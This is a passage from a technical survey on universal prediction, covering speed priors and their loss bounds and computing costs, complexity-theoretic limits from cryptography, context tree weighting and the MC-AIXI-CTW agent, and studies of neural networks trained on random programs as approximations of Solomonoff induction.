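A doubling of the running time therefore counts as much as one extra bit of length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, build a prior from the same charge:

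S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^−(length of p) / (steps p takes to print x), over all programs p that are minimal for x.

S_Kt is a variant of S_Fast, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. S_Fast is defined by a search that runs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps, so a 10-bit program gets 1 step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. Each time a program p prints x in phase i, it adds 2^−i · 2^−(length of p) to S_Fast(x). The number of the first phase in which p prints x is the length of p plus log₂ of its running time, rounded up, and all later phases together only double p's contribution. Up to a constant factor, S_Fast(x) is therefore the sum of 2^−2(length of p) / (running time of p) over all programs p that print x. This counts length twice, whereas S_Kt counts it once.

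Suppose two programs have printed the same data so far but will print different symbols next. One is 30 bits long and took 2^60 steps, about 37 years at a billion steps per second. The other is 60 bits long and took 2^20 steps, about a millisecond at the same speed.

| Penalty in bits | Short slow program | Longer fast program |
|---|---|---|
| M | 30 | 60 |
| S_Kt | 30 + 60 = 90 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
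| S_Fast | 60 + 60 = 120 | 120 + 20 = 140 |

The fast program is 30 bits longer, so M gives the slow program about a billion times its weight. S_Kt also counts the 40 doublings of running time that the fast program saves, which leaves the slow program with about a thousandth of the fast one's weight. S_Fast counts the 30 extra bits as 60, which outweighs the 40 doublings, so the slow program gets about a million times the fast one's weight. S_Fast, which is Schmidhuber's speed prior, therefore penalizes running time less relative to length than S_Kt does.

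The penalty for running time also grows as the data get longer. Suppose a 30-bit program takes n³ steps to print n symbols and a 60-bit program takes n steps. Under S_Kt the shorter program has more weight at first, the two are equal after 32,768 symbols, and after a million the longer one has about 930 times the weight of the shorter. Both programs fit every symbol, so an ordinary mixture with fixed prior weights would have kept their ratio constant. Filan and colleagues prove in general that if some program prints the sequence within a given time, the share of S_Kt held by programs that are slower by an ever-growing factor tends to zero.

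### The effect on prediction

For a deterministic sequence, the bound follows from the definition. S_Kt(x) is at least the contribution of any one program that prints x, so the total log loss is at most that program's length plus log₂ of its running time. For a 100-bit program that takes n³ steps to print n symbols, the bound is 160 bits after a million symbols, compared with 100 bits for M.

The theorem of Filan and colleagues extends this to random generators. It requires a semimeasure that an algorithm can calculate in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the length of the string) and that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. If a decision-maker who knows the generator has an expected total loss of L over n symbols, then one who uses S_Kt loses at most

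2D + 2√(L·D) more, where D is of order log n.

Solomonoff's bound has the same form, but its D is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence is. Suppose K(μ) is 20 and the time penalty has reached 60 bits after a million symbols, which makes D 55 instead of 14. If L is 100,000, the bound on the extra loss rises from about 2,400 to about 4,800. The average extra loss per symbol still tends to zero under S_Kt, but the total error may grow without limit.

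The proof needs a short, fast program for each possible outcome of a random process. As in the proof of the coding theorem, it assigns each string x a subinterval of the interval from 0 to 1, here with length equal to x's estimated probability, and converts the subintervals into codewords. A machine that decodes the codewords prints x from some input at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ of that probability. The machine runs in polynomial time, so dividing by its running time lowers the weight of x only by a polynomial factor, whose logarithm is of order log n.

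S_Fast has the same logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences, but the proof fails for random ones because the random input bits also count twice. A thousand coin tosses need 1,000 bits of input, which count as 2,000. The argument shows only that S_Fast(x) is at least about μ(x)², up to a polynomial factor. If S_Fast(x) followed μ(x)² exactly, its rescaled forecast of heads would be 9/10 for a coin that lands heads three times in four. Filan and colleagues suspect the bound fails for random sequences, but they left the question open.

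### The cost of computing them

We can approximate S_Fast(x) for a string of n bits by running only the first k phases of the search, because the later phases add at most 2^−k. S_Fast(x) may be as small as 2^−2n, so k has to be about 2n. Running that many phases takes roughly 2^(2n) steps, which is more than 10^60 for a string of 100 bits.

S_Kt takes far longer to compute, because long programs can contribute more to it. There may be 2^k relevant programs of length k, each with weight 2^−k divided by a running time as short as k steps, so together they can add 1/k. To make this small compared with a value of S_Kt(x) near 2^−n, k has to be about 2^n. The search then takes about 2^(2^n) steps, which is doubly exponential in n. A 10-bit string could require around 10^308 steps.

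Better algorithms may exist, but none can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time. If an algorithm did so for S_Kt, Putnam's construction could use it to produce, in polynomial time, a sequence on which its every guess was wrong, but the loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of wrong guesses on such a sequence. A predictor that learns every sequence in a class like this must lie outside the class, whether the class is limited by computability or by polynomial time.

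S_Fast takes only polynomial time to predict a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, while S_Kt takes exponential time. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a predictor can run in polynomial time on all data if we fix a polynomial time limit for the generators in advance. Such a predictor has no guarantee for generators that exceed the limit, whereas S_Kt needs no limit.

Another approach replaces K with a measure that is easier to calculate. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) starts with the size of the smallest automaton (a machine with fixed memory) that can work out any symbol from the digits of its position. For 010101…, the last binary digit of the position is enough. The paper's predictors run in polynomial time and have proven limits on their mistakes, but they are meant for highly repetitive sequences.

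### Simple but slow sources

S_Kt assigns a total prior probability of at most 1/t to the strings that no program can print within t steps. Each program's contribution to this total includes a factor below 1/t, and by Kraft's inequality the remaining factors add up to at most 1. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so S_Kt gives a probability of at most 1/n to the sequence ever reaching n symbols. Taken literally, the prior makes it almost certain that a record will stop before its millionth symbol. Rescaling the forecasts masks this prediction, but the prior still favors sources that need little computation.

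The table shows how much running time adds to the loss bound. For comparison, guessing with a fair coin loses 1 bit per symbol.

| Steps needed to print n symbols | Added bits after 1,000 symbols | Added bits after 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 30 | 60 |
| 2^√n | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2^n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

M loses at most 30 bits when predicting the output of a 30-bit program, even if the program's running time doubles with every symbol. For the same program, the bound on S_Kt's loss is no better than the loss from guessing by coin flip, although the true loss may be lower if a faster program prints the same symbols.

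Putnam's construction, applied to a close approximation of S_Kt, produces a sequence that S_Kt fails to predict. A short but extremely slow program generates this sequence by calculating the approximation and writing the less likely symbol each time. M's total loss on the sequence is at most the length of that program, while S_Kt loses about 1 bit per symbol forever.

The penalty for running time is small for moderately slow sources, so it is of limited use against the malign reasoners of the previous section. A simulated world that runs for 10^100 steps is penalized by only 332 bits, and the non-malign program for our data is penalized too, because it has to simulate our own universe up to the present.

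### Prediction from estimates of complexity

Another way to account for running time is to fix a limit of t steps and define K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x within that limit. We can compute K^t(x) by running every short enough program for t steps, but this takes exponential time. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard such quantities are to compute.

The central theorem in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* comes from Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*. Its condition is that a randomised algorithm, in time polynomial in t and the length n of x, can output a number that with probability at least 2/3 satisfies

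K(x) ≤ output ≤ K^t(x) + a term of order log n.

The algorithm can output any number between K and K^t, so it doesn't have to calculate K. The gap is wide if x has a short program that takes far more than t steps.

Suppose an unknown randomised program of at most s bits prints m blocks of n bits each within t steps. If the condition holds, a polynomial-time algorithm can read the earlier blocks and draw a sample for the next one. On average, at all but a fraction δ of positions, the sample's distribution is within ε of the true one, so no event's probability differs by more than ε. The theorem needs m to be at least about n²·s/(ε⁶δ⁵), while the time-unlimited method needs only about s/(ε²δ). With s = 1,000, single-bit blocks and ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem needs 10^14 bits of data and the time-unlimited method needs a million. It is an open problem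 whether an efficient method could work with the smaller amount.

Conditioning on the past is the difficult part. One can easily sample from a time-limited version of M by running a universal machine on random bits for t steps, but almost no samples would match a long history. An older sampling method takes time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly how many more bits a fast description of the history needs than the shortest one. This depth can be of order s.

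Hirahara and Nanashima therefore split the history. They supply the distant past as an extra input that doesn't count toward a program's length, and require programs to reproduce only a short recent stretch. The depth of the whole sequence is at most of order s, so when it is spread over many stretches, a typical stretch has a depth of order log t, and sampling takes polynomial time. Each stretch also adds an error of order log t. If each stretch were a single block, that error would recur at every block and could ruin the forecasts. Longer stretches contain enough blocks to make the error per block small.

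### Why cryptography stands in the way

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which turn a short secret key into a long string of bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. "Draw a random key, then print the generator's output" is a short, fast program, so the predictor in the theorem would have to learn to forecast its bits. Those forecasts would distinguish the output from coin tosses, so the theorem's condition must be false if one-way functions exist.

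If the generator's program takes 5,000 bits and the key 256, the exact universal mixture would give the correct bit a probability below one half at most 5,256 times, ignoring a constant. S_Kt adds only a few dozen bits to that total if the generator is fast. The data soon contain enough information to identify the key, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* ranks five learning goals, with sequence prediction as the most demanding. The least demanding is to predict a typical, efficiently generated rule slightly better than chance, and achieving even this would rule out one-way functions. Conversely, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, construct strong learning algorithms assuming that one-way functions don't exist.

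The theorem's condition would hold if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve on typical inputs. It is not known whether the converse is true. Since modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, the theorem is unlikely to lead to a working universal predictor. It is more useful for identifying the obstacle, since an efficient estimate of complexity would be enough to overcome it.

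*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* points out that none of this conflicts with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn every efficiently computable rule. Many of the same techniques also apply to narrower classes of sources, where efficient prediction is more likely to be possible.

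## How are these priors approximated, and how well do the approximations predict?

One way to build a working predictor from this theory is to narrow the class of programs until the average over it can be calculated exactly, as in context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995. A newer approach keeps the wide class and trains a neural network to approximate the average.

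### Context tree weighting

A context tree predicts each symbol from the few symbols before it. Each leaf holds a coin with an unknown bias, and the most recent symbols determine which coin produces the next symbol. A tree with a single leaf uses the same coin for every symbol, while a tree that splits once uses one coin after a 0 and another after a 1.

The method averages over all trees up to a fixed maximum depth D. A tree's code has one bit for each node above depth D, to show whether the node splits, and the tree's weight is 2^−(length of its code). When D = 2, there are five trees. The single leaf has a one-bit code and weight 1/2, and the other four have three-bit codes and weight 1/8 each.

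A variant of Laplace's rule predicts each coin's next symbol. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability of a 0 is (*a* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

At depth one there are only two trees, with codes 0 and 1, and each has weight 1/2. Suppose the data are 10101010… and we treat the first symbol as if it followed a 0.

| Symbols so far | Share of the one-coin tree | Share of the two-coin tree | Forecast that a 1 comes next |
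|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.986 | 0.894 |
| 16 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.944 |

After eight symbols, the one-coin tree has given the data a probability of 0.00107 and the two-coin tree 0.0748, 70 times as much. The last symbol was a 0, so the two-coin tree uses a coin that has shown four ones and no zeros, and it gives another 1 a probability of 4.5/5 = 0.9. The one-coin tree gives 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.894. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss is at most 1 bit more than that of the better tree.

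Listing the trees soon becomes impossible, because there are more than 10^181 of depth ten or less. The method avoids the list by storing one number at each node. Let KT(s) be the probability that a single coin gives to all the symbols that followed the context s. Then the number for s is

P(s) = ½·KT(s) + ½·P(0s)·P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two longer contexts that end in s. At the maximum depth, P(s) is just KT(s). The formula works because the choice of splits on one side of the tree doesn't affect the choice on the other, so the sum over all pairs of subtrees equals the product of two sums. The value at the root is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data. A new symbol changes only the nodes on the path for the current context, so with D = 10 an update recalculates 11 numbers.

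The class of trees is much narrower than the class of all programs. In the sequence 1 01 001 0001 …, each 1 comes after one more zero than the last. A short program prints this sequence, so M makes few errors on it. But once the runs of zeros are longer than D, the D symbols before each 1 are the same as those before many of the zeros, so no tree in the class can predict when the next 1 is due.

### An agent built on context trees

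Joel Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI with an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). The agent replaces AIXI's mixture over all environment programs with a mixture over context trees, which predicts each bit of a percept from recent actions and percepts. It also replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo search, which simulates many possible futures, spends more simulations on actions that look promising, and chooses the action with the highest average reward.

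The tests included small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a simplified Pac-Man with a limited view. The agent started without the rules of any of them. It came close to the best possible play in the small games. It kept improving at Pac-Man but remained well short of good play. It also took random actions at a rate that fell over time, so its exploration didn't rely on the Bayesian rule alone.

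These results were impressive for a single agent in 2011, but the design scales poorly because a tree of depth 100 covers only the last four cycles if each cycle takes 25 bits to record.

An agent that plans with an approximate model favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example with 20 binary actions. Every sequence of actions earns a reward with probability 1/2, except twenty zeros, which earns it with probability 1/4. The learned model predicts 3/4 for twenty zeros and is correct for every other sequence. An agent that chooses actions at random during training tries twenty zeros about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the model's loss per episode. The planner still chooses twenty zeros, because the model gives that sequence the highest probability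 of reward.

Li and Teng found an error of order η·2^K(μ) for predictors, where η is the average excess loss. Suwandi proves that for an agent this error can grow to κ·η·2^K(μ), where κ is the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes some history more likely than it was in training. An environment can be rare in the prior and also require actions that were rare in training, and in the worst case the corresponding factors, 2^K(μ) and κ, multiply.

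### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of random programs. Their language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a tape of 200 cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, form loops, and print. The sampler draws each new instruction only when the running program needs it, so it spends no time on code that never runs. Each program stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. (This step limit is a much cruder charge for running time than a speed prior.)

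In an ideal limit, this training produces Solomonoff's predictor.

1. The outputs of a universal machine fed random bits are samples from M. With limits on steps, program length and output length, they are samples from a computable version of M.
2. Training lowers the average log loss of the network's forecasts. The lowest possible loss comes from forecasting each symbol with the frequency at which it follows the same beginning in the training data.
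3. With more samples, these frequencies approach the forecasts of the limited version of M. As the limits rise too, they approach the forecasts of M itself, rescaled to add up to 1.

The toy machine with four programs illustrates step 2. Among a million of its outputs, about 812,500 begin with 0 and 281,250 begin with 01. A fully trained network's predicted probability that a 1 follows an initial 0 would therefore be 281,250/812,500, or 0.346, the value given by the definition of M.

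The argument assumes that the network can represent these forecasts and that training finds them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. The amount of data is also far from the limit, since training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total. There are about 282 million different programs of ten instructions, so a particular one would probably never come up. The networks can therefore predict the output of most longer programs only by generalising from others.

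The experiments compared Transformers, the networks used in language models, with several recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The recurrent networks included LSTMs, which are designed to keep information for longer, and versions with an added stack or tape. Each type came in three sizes, and the largest Transformer had only six layers. The data came from random programs, random context trees and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers.

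| Data | Results at the training length, 256 symbols | Results at 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Context trees | The large Transformer matches exact context tree weighting, and the large LSTM comes close | LSTMs do best, Transformers fail |
| Algorithmic tasks | The large Transformer is best by a clear margin | Transformers fail |
| Random programs | Larger networks generally do better | LSTMs hold up best, Transformers deteriorate quickly |

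The context tree result is the strongest because the exact answer is available for comparison. The network was never given the weighting formula, but its predictions nearly match those of the Bayesian average. No exact answer is available for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. They calculated it by removing useless instructions from the program that generated each sequence and counting about 2.8 bits for each remaining instruction. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs. But M adds up the weights of all programs that print the same output, so its loss may be far below the bound, and beating the bound doesn't show that a network is close to M.

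Networks trained only on random programs also did better than random guessing on the other data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the context trees. The paper describes the transfer as remarkable, although the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

### Choosing which programs to train on

Most random programs print nothing interesting; in BrainPhoque, only about one in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the interesting programs and sampled new programs from it, which raised the interesting share from 0.02% to 2.5%. They also proved that such a change in sampling keeps the mixture universal, under conditions close to those in Sterkenburg's result on biased coins. They hadn't yet retrained their networks on data from the new programs.

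Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trained a Transformer on the output of random computations and found that it could predict some real data it had never trained on. With further training on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than a model trained from scratch.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced the fixed distribution over programs with a second network that learns which programs to write. They rewarded this network for data that would push the predictor further in the direction it was already learning. Rewarding it for output that was hard to predict would have failed, because a program can always produce such output by printing random bytes.

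Neither network trained on natural data, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. As computing power increased, the predictor's loss on text, images, speech and music still fell along a predictable curve. The predictor also learned new tasks from examples in its input. Given pairs of numbers and their sums, it got the last four binary digits of the sum right after about four examples and all eight after about eight.

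A predictor trained on samples from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior over the same programs improved much more slowly than one trained by self-play, and it learned little from examples. Most samples from the fixed prior are wasted. The generating network in self-play had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512 of training, while 164 million programs from the fixed prior included none. Training on a hand-designed set of grammars gave better results than either method on text and code, but worse than self-play on images and sound.

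In the idealised theory, the fixed and learned distributions over programs can both be universal, in which case their total losses differ by at most a constant. In these experiments, that constant mattered most. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the advantage would persist in larger ones.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Their main supporting evidence is that Transformers can imitate any Turing machine if their numbers have unlimited precision. This doesn't show that training finds the weights needed to do so.

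They also suggest that a network could represent a mixture of programs by averaging the weights of networks that each run one program. This doesn't work in general. For example, a network with two hidden units can output x by computing r(x) − r(−x), where r replaces negative numbers with 0. Swapping the hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

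Young and Witbrock acknowledge evidence against their hypothesis. Transformers generalise worse on tasks that need more memory, and those trained on random programs failed on longer sequences, although the way they encoded positions may explain this. Young and Witbrock also suggest that a Transformer may instead resemble a mixture of simpler machines, such as ones with a fixed amount of memory. This alternative fits the experiments better, since the closest match measured so far is with a mixture of context trees.

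*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the stronger claim that training a language model provably approximates M. Its construction has three steps.

1. A language model that gives a text x the probability P(x) can compress x to about −log₂ P(x) bits. The compressed text, together with the model and a decoder, is a program that prints x.
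2. Build the model's weights into the universal machine, so that they no longer count towards the program's length.
3. Add up the weights 2^−(length) of all the programs of this kind that print x. They are only some of the programs that M counts, so their total is at most M(x). The total rises as the model's loss on x falls.

The inequality in step 3 is correct, but it is the familiar dominance argument, which shows that M predicts nearly as well as the language model. The same construction works for any computable predictor, including one that always forecasts a fair coin. Showing that the language model approximates M also requires the converse, that the language model predicts nearly as well as M, and no step proves this. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can match M this closely on every computable sequence.

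Step 2 also involves a large constant. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits before compression. On an ordinary universal machine, this construction adds those bits to the bound on M's loss, which makes the guarantee useless for a text of a few thousand words.

Wan and Mei's theorem about forecasts has another gap. M's forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and they approximate it with the ratio of lower bounds on those values. They don't prove that this approximation is valid, and two distributions that agree up to a constant factor can give opposite forecasts for the next symbol.

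They also tested the prediction that a language model learns a classification task better from examples whose correct label it had given a low probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, such examples led to higher accuracy than examples on which the model was already confident. The gain ranged from 13 percentage points for one small model to 0.1 for a larger one. The technique may be useful, but many theories of learning would also predict this result, and the comparison didn't include randomly chosen examples.

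The theorems in this area concern ideal limits or hold for every computable predictor, and their link to actual language models is an analogy. Suwandi also notes that this literature doesn't establish how close any deployed predictor is to the ideal mixture.

If a trained language model has a prior over sequences, it is the probability distribution the model assigns to whole texts before any prompt. Training pushes this prior towards the distribution of the training text. A prompt then narrows down the kind of text, much as data shift the weights in a mixture. For a network trained on random programs, this prior approximates the time-limited version of M on one particular machine. Ordinary language model training favors texts that short programs can print only to the extent that people tend to write such texts.

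### The prior of an untrained network

A network also has a prior in another sense. If we choose its weights at random, it computes some function, and some functions come up far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this prior for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^128 such functions, so each would almost never appear if all were equally likely. Random networks produce simple ones, such as "always answer no", very often. (K is incomputable, so the researchers measured simplicity by how well a standard compression method shortens the list of a function's outputs.)

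The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, while the number of functions grows exponentially. The two effects nearly cancel, as they do under the weights 2^−K. Mingard and colleagues combined the networks' prior with the training data by Bayes' rule and accurately predicted which functions ordinary training would find. When they weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the networks' initial weights from a wider range, the networks generalised worse on simple targets.

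This is good evidence that architecture alone can favour simple functions, which helps explain how networks generalise to programs they never saw in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that even training on samples from M does not determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs. The success of such networks must therefore come partly from a bias they had before training.

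This is still far from a universal prior. A function of seven inputs has at most about 128 bits of complexity, so changing the machine used to measure K could completely reorder the functions. A network of fixed size also can't represent every program. The same paper cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that the functions narrow networks can compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. These regions resemble the ones that the learning coefficient measures. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and the paper leaves open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training.

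### Does explaining generalisation require universal induction?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, published in September 2026, uses a counting argument to argue that learning needs a bias from outside the data. It proposes a bias towards predictors that are accessible to us, meaning those that a short program can produce given everything we already know. For example, the title *Hamlet* is a short description of the whole text for someone who owns a copy.

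The formal version puts the background information q on an extra input tape, as in Hutter's earlier proposal. Let M^q be the resulting universal distribution. If p is the program of a rival predictor, then on any data x

(loss of M^q) − (loss of p) ≤ log₂(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)) + a constant.

The logarithm is the number of bits that M^q would save on x if it also had p as background information, so it measures the information about the data that p contains and q lacks. The paper also proves that if an r-bit program writes p, with or without random bits, the average saving is at most r bits plus a constant, so a short program can't create much of this information.

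This treats a language model more sensibly than building its weights into the machine. If q contains the training text, the code that trains the model can recreate the weights from it. If that code takes 10 million bits, M^q's loss is on average at most about 10 million bits higher than the model's, rather than 112 billion.

The theorem shows that no accessible predictor can do much better than M^q, but it doesn't explain why a language model predicts well. According to the paper, M^q itself may predict badly. Its accuracy depends on whether the background information is relevant to the future, which is again an inductive assumption.

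M^q also has unlimited computing time, and the paper does not address time limits. M^q can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, for example, which no efficient predictor can do. M^q therefore can't explain why networks succeed, because an explanation has to account for what they can learn in the time available.

The word "requires" in the title is the weakest part. The counting argument shows that some bias is necessary, but the bias need not be universal. Context tree weighting predicts well on sources with a short memory, and its own prior and error bound explain why. A defender can reply that someone still has to justify choosing context trees, and that a universal prior covers that choice while adding a constant to the error bound. This is a fair reply for a learner that has to face every possible problem. But identifying the narrower bias that a particular network has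 is more informative for explaining why it generalises on one kind of data.
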